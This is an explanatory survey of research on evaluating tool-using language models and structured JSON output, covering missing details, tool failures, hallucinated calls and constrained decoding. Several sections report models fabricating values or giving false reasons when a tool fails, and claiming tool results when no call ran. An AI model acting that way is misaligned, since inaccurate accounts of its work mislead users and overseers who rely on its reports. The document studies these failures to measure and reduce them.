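When a detail is removed from a request, a model may still be able to infer it from the rest. *StateAlign* (2026) therefore requires the editing model to delete the value and any code, alias or name that would identify it, keep everything else, and make the message read as if the user had forgotten to include the detail. For example, a request for tomorrow's weather in Lyon for a cycling trip would lose the city but still mention the trip.

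Whether the assistant should ask for more information also depends on its tools. If the refund assistant can search for orders by email address, a customer who gives an email address but no order number has supplied enough information. The assistant should look up the order, and a test that required a follow-up question would wrongly penalise it for doing so.

Scoring is also difficult because asking for the missing value isn't the only acceptable response. The judging rules in *UniACE* (2026) also allow a model to use a reasonable default or infer the value from context. A model scores zero if it invents a value, and it must not assume a critical value without explanation. Celsius is a sensible default for a weather report in France, but a refund request has no sensible default order number. A missing year in a request for statistics is less clear. The latest year might be a fair choice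 if the model tells the user, but Gemini 3 Flash's unexplained choice of 2020 in *AgentAbstain* would break the rule against silent assumptions.

In When2Call, the Qwen models and xLAM, a model family built for tool calling, asked a follow-up question more than half the time when a detail was missing. But they still often chose a call with the detail filled in instead.

Models can also invent argument names. *System 1 agents* (2026) tested nine language-model agents with tools that included medical imaging software and biomedical databases. None called a tool that didn't exist, but three used argument names that weren't in the schema, in 19 to 53 calls per test setting. These are the easy errors to catch, because a validator can reject an unknown name.

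### When the tool returns nothing usable

If the refund assistant makes a correct call and the database returns garbage, the only honest reply is that the lookup failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests only this situation. Its 1,024 items cover 16 fictional business systems, such as a bank and a warehouse, and each item asks for an exact value that only a tool could supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool, which fails in one of eight ways, and repeating the call never helps.

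A judge model sorts the replies into four groups. In one example, the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns the text "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok". An honest report says the service returned an unreadable value. A hedged answer passes on a value with a warning. A fabrication states a value without a warning, whether the model invents $4,182.30 or repeats "#Zx!!" as the balance. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as not being allowed to see balances.

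The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Fabrications and unfaithful refusals together made up 14.1% of replies, nearly all of them fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Fabricated value or false excuse |
|---|---|
| An error message (timeout or server fault) | 0% |
| "ok", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
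| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "ok", with out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| "ok", with unreadable text | 23.3% |
| "ok", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

When the tool reported its own failure, the model always passed that on. It made mistakes only when it had to infer the failure from the data, as when the factory agent mistook an empty result for a clean record. A developer can therefore prevent many of these mistakes without changing the model, by having the software return an error whenever a result is unusable.

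The 14.1% is an average over eight equally common types of failure, so a product whose tools mostly time out would do much better. The worst rates also need some caution, because the test counts a reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" the same as one that invents a sum, though the first would puzzle a customer without misleading them.

None of the nine widely used agent frameworks that the researchers checked includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. Their remedy makes the model write a status line, OK or FAILED, before it answers. This cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%; 92 replies improved and one got worse. It seems to work because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. However, every tool in the test fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The remedy also needs testing with tools that work.

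In 336 of the items, the user asks for something the tool was never designed to provide, so a model that declines for that reason is telling the truth. The judge wrongly marked some of these refusals as false excuses, and a human reviewer who checked ten of these verdicts agreed with none of them. Sethi and colleagues left all 336 items out of the main results.

A tool can also return a believable result that is wrong. In one of the tasks by Liu and colleagues, a model had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location and symptom logs. The locations were physically impossible, but none of eleven models questioned them.

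### When the tool never ran

A model can also report a result when no call took place. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) looked for this in the records of 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The tools always return the same weather for the same city and date, so a program can recompute what each agent should have seen and check its reply without a judge model.

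Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of the runs contained a reported result or action that no tool output supported. GPT-4o did this in none of its 50 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of its 200. The simple rule used to find these cases misses about a third of those that a judge model would flag, so the true rates are probably higher.

The harness caused much of the problem. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer without running the call. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed nothing. In those runs, the model wrote a predicted result before the tool could run. The harness could have prevented this by stopping the model as soon as it finished writing the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface.

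A grader that looks for words from a reference text can miss invented results. On the same 306 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with this kind of grader and 5.6% with Gurram's program. The reference texts only described the task, with phrases like "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an invented forecast that mentioned Mumbai could pass.

### When the reply misreports a good result

Even if the right tool runs and returns the right record, the model still has to describe it. *ToolHACE*, a dataset by Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), marks the exact words in a reply that the tool's output doesn't support. Here is how its categories would apply if the order record gave a price of 59 dollars and a delivery date of 12 November:

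| Category | Example at the refund desk | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | "It cost 95 dollars" | "95" |
| Overgeneration | "It arrived on 12 November and has a two-year guarantee" | The guarantee |
| Missing tool | "I can also book a courier for you", when no tool does that | The whole offer |
| Undergeneration | Leaves out the delivery date the customer asked for | None |
| Correct | "It cost 59 dollars and arrived on 12 November" | None |

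Undergeneration is a fault but not a hallucination, since the reply states nothing false or unsupported.

To avoid marking words by hand in all 48,741 examples, the researchers made many of them by starting from a correct reply and changing the tool's output. If they replace 59 with 95 in the record, the "59" in the reply becomes an error whose location they already know. If they delete the delivery date from the record, the date in the reply becomes an unsupported claim. For the missing-tool category, they added a sentence offering an action that no available tool could perform.

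Errors made this way can share superficial patterns that make them easy to detect. At one stage, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found them without using the tool's output. The researchers rewrote those endings and added similar phrases to correct replies. They also removed a link between a reply's length and its category. Ten people then checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the category.

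Qwen3.5-2B, a small model trained on this dataset, was much better at detecting that a reply contained an error (average F1 of 95) than at locating the faulty words (79). Kimi 2.6, without special training, scored 66 and 68. When the small model was trained instead on errors in answers based on ordinary documents, it scored only 44 on locating the words, so a detector built for document summaries may do poorly on tool results. Qwen's advantage over Kimi may come partly from learning how the researchers create errors, because most of its training examples were produced by the same process as the test.

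The team also collected replies from four small models without planting any errors. Of the 2,155 faulty replies it reported, about 33% left out needed information, 30% added unsupported claims, 23% referred to a missing tool and 14% contradicted the tool.

### How often coding agents make false assumptions

Coding agents make many tool calls, so their records can be used to measure how common inventions are in longer work. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 attempts by SWE-agent, a harness in which a model fixes software bugs by reading files, editing them and running commands. They counted a call as hallucinated if it relied on something that didn't exist, such as a missing file. Two people reviewed each candidate hallucination, and a third settled disagreements.

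They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls out of 120,801, or about 8%. These are the main types:

| False assumption about | Share of hallucinated calls |
|---|---|
| Files, folders and paths | 43.3% |
| Python packages and the names defined in them | 41.9% |
| The tools' own formats, or the state of the editor | 14.7% |

At least one such call appeared in 46.6% of failed attempts and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed attempts were nearly twice as long and so had more chances to include one, which means the gap may overstate how damaging the calls are. Per call, the rates were much closer, at about 8.2% and 6.2%.

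When a hallucinated command failed, agents that recovered took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to correct it. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the command, carried on for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

Shan and colleagues then built a program that checks each call against the actual files and packages before it runs. In 79 live tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agents solved about as many tasks as before. Most of these faulty calls seem to waste time without affecting whether the agent solves the task. Some are hardly hallucinations, since human programmers also try a likely path and read the error message to see if it was right.

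### Should a rejected call count as much as one that runs?

Of the 9,595 hallucinated calls, the harness rejected 4,880 outright and the other 4,715 failed when they ran. The researchers found these calls by searching for errors, so the count would miss any made-up value that the software accepted, which is the most harmful kind.

Gurram measured the harm from wrong arguments by comparing matched runs of the same task by the same model. In one run of each pair, the harness changed one argument in the first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely noticed that the result was for the wrong city, and so rarely repeated the call. When three judge models scored the same runs against the task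 descriptions, they found an increase of only 2.5 points.

A rejected call should therefore count for much less than one that runs, if errors are judged by their consequences. Suppose two assistants each invent ten order numbers in a thousand requests. The shop's software rejects nine of the first assistant's numbers because no such orders exist, but only one of the second's, because the other nine belong to other customers. If a rejected call costs a cent in extra processing and one that runs costs 36 dollars to put right, the first assistant costs the shop about 36 dollars and the second about 324.

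However, a rejected call is as much evidence of a tendency to guess as an accepted one. Both assistants guessed ten times when they should have asked, and whether a guess matches a real order is mostly luck. A shop with looser checks would also accept more of the guesses, so a score that ignored rejected calls would partly measure the harness and could even reward bad behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate barely changed when Gurram altered its arguments, but only because the model rarely ran a tool.

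A single count can't serve both purposes, so a test should record every invented call and whether it was rejected, failed with an error, or returned a result. This would also clarify the results for renamed tools. Any harness would reject a call to `book_flight` after the tool had been renamed `trip_reservation`, while a call to the wrong tool from the list might go through and change a real booking. The test should also record the sequence of calls, because an assistant that responds to a rejected order number by guessing another may eventually guess one that belongs to a real customer.

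## How is structured output tested?

Checking the JSON, the schema and the values was enough for the refund assistant's three-field database record. Many real records also contain lists or optional fields, so a tester also has to check whether anything is missing.

Suppose order 48213 also included a kettle for 25 dollars, and the customer returns both items. The record should look like this:

```json
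{"order_id": "48213",
 "items": [{"name": "blender", "amount": 59.00},
           {"name": "kettle", "amount": 25.00}]}
```

An output can fail at any of four levels:

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The text parses as JSON | The last bracket is missing |
| It fits the schema | The blender's amount is the text "fifty-nine" |
| All expected fields are there | The list contains only the blender |
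| The values are right | The kettle's amount is 52 dollars |

A schema can require every item to have a name and an amount, but it can't specify how many items this customer returned. A record listing only the blender would pass a schema check even though it would leave the customer 25 dollars short.

### How constrained decoding works

To write each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop, which goes roughly like this:

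1. A program called a grammar engine looks at the text so far and works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema.
2. It builds a *mask*, $m$, which is 1 for each permitted token and 0 for every other token.
3. The model assigns its probabilities, $p$, as usual, and the software multiplies each one by the mask.
4. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their sum. This is *renormalisation*.
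5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. It stops at a special end token, which the engine permits only when the record is complete.

The new probability of a token $t$ is therefore

$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}$$

Suppose the assistant is recording the blender refund and has just written `"amount": `. The schema requires a number here.

| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | After renormalising |
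|---|---|---|---|
| `59` | 0.45 | 1 | 0.60 |
| `95` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A quotation mark, to start a text value | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| `null` | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The mask now prevents the assistant from writing "fifty-nine" in words. But the right amount is still only one and a half times as likely as the wrong one, because the engine enforces the schema without any information about the blender's price. The mask also removed `null`, which was the model's only way to abstain.

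This is why constrained decoding can guarantee at most the first two levels. It can force a required field to appear, but it can't add the missing kettle or correct a price. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) makes the same point about electronic circuits. It found that only three of GPT-4o-mini's outputs (2.0%) broke the schema, and one of those was a reply in conversational Spanish. Constrained decoding would have turned that reply into JSON, though not necessarily into the circuit the user wanted, and it can't detect a design with no connection to ground.

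Output can't pass even the first two levels unless the model finishes the record. A decoder can keep generating permitted text, such as one nested list inside another, until it runs out of tokens. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, but the existing methods it tested still had schema-validity rates well below 100%.

### JSONSchemaBench: can the engines handle real schemas?

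To find out how well the engines handle schemas that people actually use, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 of them from public code, function definitions, the *Washington Post*'s publishing system and other sources. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the structured output features of OpenAI and Gemini.

They measured coverage in two ways. *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the model then produces an output that fits the schema. The *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

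The table compares fairly simple schemas for function calls with large ones from GitHub, which have 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: output fits | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: output fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
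| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | Not reported |

OpenAI accepted few of the large schemas but complied with all of those. XGrammar accepted far more and complied with 41% of them. OpenAI's behaviour is arguably safer for a business, because a developer learns about a rejected schema before the product goes live. The open-source engines all ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the two companies. Outlines also failed on many schemas because it exceeded the test's 40-second time limits.

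Constrained decoding can make a model faster. On the function-call schemas, Guidance took about 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for the model alone and 30 for both llama.cpp and Outlines. Guidance saves time by skipping ahead when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

To measure quality, the researchers gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, three reasoning tasks with short answers. It solved 80.1% of a set of school maths problems without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with constraints. Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format harms reasoning. These tasks need only two fields, so they provide little evidence about long records.

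Guidance did best on most of these measures. The benchmark's code is hosted by the same GitHub organisation as Guidance, so independent checks would be welcome. A later audit supports the finding that XGrammar is permissive. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of XGrammar on 305 schemas that their own engine had rejected as too difficult. XGrammar accepted 298, but for 124 of these they found a complete JSON text that it would allow even though the text broke the schema. For example, one schema required an object with named fields, but XGrammar allowed the bare number 0.

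The schemas were unusually hard, so 124 out of 305 isn't a general error rate. The audit also tested only what the engine would permit, which may differ from what a model would write. Developers who use constrained decoding should still run an ordinary validator on the output.

### Checking the output and trying again

If a validator is needed anyway, it may be simpler to let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it fails. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, tried this on the same 9,558 schemas. When an output failed, they sent the validator's error message back to the model, up to five times.

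| Model | Built-in structured output | Free writing, first attempt | Free writing, after retries | Time, built-in and with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% | 86% | 94% | 1.7 s and 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 91% | 98% | 1.9 s and 3.1 s |

In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, checking and retrying covered about 95% of schemas, while some popular constrained decoders covered only 50%. Checking and retrying usually added one to three seconds per schema.

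Most of the improvement came before any retry. GPT-5 nano went from 50% to 86% when it wrote freely instead of using the built-in feature, probably because that feature doesn't support many of the schemas. Some JSON Schema rules, such as requiring an amount only if the refund is approved, can't be expressed in the kind of grammar these engines use. The error messages helped mainly with the largest schemas, where GPT-5 nano reached 92.1% with them and 86.6% when it started over without them.

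Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study counts every schema equally, and a company that writes its own schemas can keep them simple. The refund shop's three-field schema uses only basic features, so the 50% figure is no reason for the shop to give up constrained decoding. Retrying also relies on a validator that checks only the form of the output, so a model can pass by making up a missing order number.

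### The Structured Output Benchmark: are the values right?

None of these tests checks whether the values in the record are correct. The Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, compares each value with an answer key. It covers 21 models and three kinds of source: text from questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, images from PDF pages, and audio from recorded meetings.

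Its main measure is value accuracy. Let $G$ be the set of fields in the answer key, $g(f)$ the key's value for field $f$, and $v(f)$ the model's value:

$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{f \in G : v(f) = g(f)\}|}{|G|}$$

If the assistant gets the order number and the refund decision right but writes $95 instead of $59, its value accuracy is 2/3. If it writes the amount as "fifty-nine", the record breaks the schema and scores 0, even though the other two fields are right. A schema failure also sets the scores for completeness and partly correct values to 0.

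Another rule penalises records whose set of fields differs too much from the key's. If a model leaves out one optional field of four and gets the other three right, it scores 0 on a text record and 68% on an image or audio record.

GPT-5.4, the overall leader, produced output that matched the schema 99.3% of the time. It got 79.8% of values right, and 46.9% of its text and image records were correct in every field. These are weighted averages in which harder schemas count for more, and text makes up about 93% of the weight.

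The best results for each source show how much those averages hide:

| Source | Records | Average length in tokens | Best value accuracy | Most records fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 919 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 52.6% |
| Images | 209 | 527 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 13.0% |
| Audio | 115 | 7,373 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Under 1% |

Singh and colleagues gave the models text versions of the pages and human transcripts of the meetings, instead of images and recordings, so that the test would measure extraction and not image or speech recognition. A product that had to transcribe the meetings itself would probably do worse.

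### How much of the gap is real?

The records score 99.3% for form and 79.8% for the accuracy of their values, but some of the values marked wrong are right by any sensible standard.

The benchmark requires an exact match with the answer key, so it rejects "United States" where the key has "American" and "First of December" where the key has "December 1st". This matters most for meetings, where the key may contain a phrase such as "Write baseline for prototype" that a model could reasonably word in many ways. One example schema also requires a field that explains the reasoning. If the key contains a full sentence there, almost no model will reproduce it exactly.

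Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives credit for shared words. It raises GPT-5.4 from 79.8% to 86.9% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23.7% to 46.4% on audio. But word overlap doesn't reliably measure meaning. "25 to 35" scores 0.57 against a key of "15 to 35 years", although the age is wrong, while "United States" scores zero against "American". The paper gives examples of real errors and of harmless rewording but doesn't count either.

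List items are also compared by position. If the assistant recorded the kettle before the blender, both names and both amounts would be marked wrong, and only the order number would match. Comparing by position makes sense for the steps of a recipe but not for a set of refunds.

The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could, arguing that the answers are already in the supplied text. But many of the text questions require the model to combine two passages, so reasoning might well have helped. The test also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

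The answer keys are another source of error. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the text records still had a mistake after review. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted keys for the text records, which people then accepted or edited. It is also one of the ranked models, so it could have a small advantage in wording. A model from the researchers' own company, JigsawStack, ranked sixth.

The zeroing rule can also make a formatting problem look like inaccurate values. GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.7% on value accuracy, 13 points below GPT-5.4, but only 84.5% of its records passed the schema. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy on records that passed, which is 78.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 80.4% for GPT-5.4. Fixing GPT-OSS-20B's formatting could therefore close most of the gap.

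The true share of correct values is therefore probably higher than 79.8%, but some of the errors are real. For example, differences in wording or list order can't explain why a target age of 15 became 25.

### Does enforcing the schema improve the values?

Singh and colleagues reran three models on the audio records, this time with the provider enforcing the schema. The last column below uses the same division as before.

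| Model | Passed the schema | Value accuracy | Value accuracy on records that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Value accuracy rose for the two Gemini models because fewer of their records scored zero. On records that passed, enforcement made almost no difference. (GPT-5.4 passed less often with enforcement, which the paper doesn't explain.)

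*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for reference, on 995 workplace emails, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment. It compared five ways of asking for JSON. The two that worked best both included the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also enforced the schema during generation.

| Total across the models | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
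|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| No usable record | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement almost eliminated unusable output, but wrong values rose by nearly half. Part of that rise comes from how errors are counted. An unusable output has no fields to mark wrong, so its wrong values are counted only when enforcement makes it usable. About four wrong values in each of these newly usable records would account for the whole increase.

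GPT-4o's results suggest that counting isn't the full explanation. It had few if any unusable outputs to rescue, yet its records with at least one error rose from 473 to 555. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) reports a smaller effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Enforcement raised the share of records that fit the schema by 3.1 points and lowered value accuracy by 2.2 points.

Ahn and colleagues built reports around real spreadsheets and used a program to check that each value in the answer key appeared in the spreadsheet. This makes disputes over wording less likely than in a test whose answer keys contain summaries. Training Qwen3-4B on 18,560 such examples raised its value accuracy on new ones from 68.8% to 90.7%. The benefit was less clear on real documents, where training improved the structure more reliably than the values.

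### Strict and lenient scoring

Unlike Singh and colleagues, Tenckhoff and colleagues give partial credit. A text value whose characters nearly match the answer key earns part of a point, and one that differs by no more than a tenth of its characters earns full credit. This means a stray full stop doesn't lower the score, but neither would one wrong digit in a 16-digit tracking number, even though the owner couldn't find the parcel with it.

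The second score counts a record as correct only if every field in it is correct. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, an open model that a company can run on its own computers, both scored 0.96 on fields and 0.52 on whole records. A shop that feeds records straight into its accounts needs the whole-record score.

### When the answer key is wrong

A strict test can mark correct output as wrong if its answer key contains errors. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that many apparent model errors were errors in the answer keys, and that every public dataset they examined had a substantial number of them. In a dataset of personal information, an email mentions an examination on 18/01/1960, and the key records that as someone's date of birth. In a financial dataset, the key lists "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence but omits it from another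 that uses the word the same way.

Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which makes software for finding such errors, and they give examples but no overall error rate. However, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found the same problem in another public dataset, and dropped one of the 100 items because its "correct" answer was just a copy of the schema.

Small error rates greatly lower scores for whole records. The personal information dataset has 56 fields per record. If a random 1% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would match every field in only $0.99^{56}$, or about 57%, of the records.

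Cleanlab corrected two of the public datasets and built two new ones. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give these results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Dataset | GPT-5: fields right | GPT-5: whole records right | Gemini 3 Pro: fields right | Gemini 3 Pro: whole records right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 94.9% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
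| Personal information | 97.9% | 46.0% | 97.9% | 44.0% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| Data tables | 95.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% | 77.0% |

So the gap between form and content remains with better answer keys, at least for these models from 2025. The high field scores for personal information could be misleading, however, because most of the 56 fields are empty in any one message. In Goh and Mueller's example, a receipt for a course fee, only four fields have a value. A model that returned `null` for every field would get 52 of the 56 right, or 93%.

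## Does requiring a format make answers worse?

When a model puts a wrong amount in a valid record, it may have misread the order, or the JSON requirement may have made it worse at calculating the refund. If the format causes errors, a score from free text doesn't show how accurate the model will be in a product that requires JSON. The shop might pick a model that gets 95% of refunds right in prose, then find it gets only 85% right when filling in database records. Few published scores would show this drop, since most benchmarks don't require structured output and BFCL leaves its format sensitivity test out of its overall score.

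### The dispute over a 2024 paper

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that format requirements lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter requirements generally did more harm. The tasks included school maths problems and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, a required format sometimes helped.

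The main objection came in November 2024 from .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the prompts weren't equivalent. The free-text prompt told the model how to lay out its answer, but a JSON prompt from the same experiment told it only to use "the tool", without mentioning JSON, describing a tool or naming any fields. Kurt reran the last-letter puzzle on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the required fields. The model got 73% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 77% when the software also enforced it.

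The company has an obvious interest in this result, but an outside check partly supports it. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, got similar results for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini, however, still did worse in JSON on one task, which required tracking objects as people swapped them. It got 95% right in free text and 90% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it got 93% right in free text and 66% with the schema. Better prompts therefore removed much of the loss that Tam and colleagues had reported, but not all of it.

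### Why the order of the fields matters

Tam and colleagues noticed that on the last-letter puzzle, every reply GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the text in the "reason" field could not influence the answer.

Suppose a customer bought a blender for 59 dollars and a kettle for 25 with a 10% discount, and now returns both. The correct refund is 75.60 dollars. If the answer comes first, the model might write this:

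```json
{"answer": 84.00,
 "reasoning": "59 + 25 = 84. Less 10%, that is 75.60."}
```

It had to commit to an amount before it had written any working, and it forgot the discount. The working that follows is correct but comes too late to change the answer. (The model might also have made up a reason why 84 was right.) With the fields the other way round, the working is already in the text when the model writes the amount:

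```json
{"reasoning": "59 + 25 = 84. Less 10%, that is 75.60.",
 "answer": 75.60}
```

An ordinary schema check accepts both records, because the order of fields has no meaning in JSON.

Leaving out the reasoning field can do the same damage. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 56% of a set of hard maths problems in free text. It solved 17% with a schema that allowed only an answer, and 59% with one that added a reasoning field. Tool calls can cause the same problem. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a tool call, it wrote the arguments without any working, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

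### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and can also enforce it through constrained decoding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of each separately. They had each model answer in free text, then with a format request added to the prompt, and then with that same prompt plus constrained decoding. Because the last two conditions used the same prompt, any difference between them must come from the decoder.

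They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four smaller commercial ones, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. These are the averages for the open models on those tasks:

| Condition | Right answers | Output in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
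| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by about four points, and enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Lee and colleagues conclude that better decoders can recover only a small part of the loss.

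That conclusion fits the averages better than it fits the case most developers care about. On maths problems in JSON, asking for the format lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 6.6 points and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3, so the decoder accounted for about two fifths of the loss.

Three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored almost as well, and sometimes better, when the prompt asked for a format. But enforcing XML on GPT-5.4 nano lowered its maths score by 59 points, while enforcing JSON caused no comparable drop. Under enforced XML, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation.

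The best remedy was to let the model reason first and format afterwards. In one version, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, but roughly doubles the number of tokens. The other version switches on the model's hidden reasoning, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11.

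Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, made the same separation on 200 school maths problems and came to the opposite conclusion. Asking for JSON raised accuracy for two open models and cost the third, Llama 3.1 8B, 3.4 points. Enforcement then cost Qwen3-8B only 1.2 points but Llama 25.3. (A third model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 4.4 points, but that measurement was noisy.)

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON lowered its score on competition maths by about nine points but raised its score on school maths. Fan's explanation is that a format does the most harm when a problem is near the limit of the model's ability. In Fan's tests, JSON changed scores on school maths by four points at most. On the hard maths problems, it made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 62% to 34%.

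### Wrong answers in valid JSON

Very small models, which can run on a phone or a cheap computer, have the least capacity to spare. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON. In another, the software enforced a schema that allowed only an answer. The published rates imply this breakdown of the replies:

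| Reply | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Right answer, invalid | 7.7% | 0% |
| Wrong answer, valid | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Wrong answer, invalid | 30.8% | About 0% |

Enforcing the format made practically every reply valid, but nearly nine in ten were valid and wrong. A program would accept those wrong replies, whereas without enforcement it would have rejected almost two fifths of all replies, and someone could have dealt with them.

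Ray also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to book a meeting. All its calendar records were valid in both conditions, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. Of the 104 failures, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that enforcing a format can make an answer worse, because malformed output can't explain the difference. But the prompt printed in the paper doesn't list the required fields, and such a small model seems unlikely to have guessed their exact names 200 times out of 200. The actual prompt presumably contained more, so it is hard to confirm that both conditions used the same one.

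Enforcing the schema didn't make every small model less accurate. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly with the schema than without it. In a smaller experiment, Ray found that solving the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards got 40.7% of answers right, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema.

### The October 2026 study

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the decoder has been blamed for effects caused by differences in prompts and output formats. They compared enforced with unenforced output in eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and expected format for both.

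They begin with a proof. Fix the prompt and the model's reasoning, and let $y^*$ be the right answer, written as $T$ tokens. At step $t$, the decoder leaves a share $Z_t$ of the model's probability on permitted tokens and removes the rest. If the right answer obeys the constraint, its new probability is

$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. In the earlier blender example, $Z_t$ was 0.75, which is why the correct 59 rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

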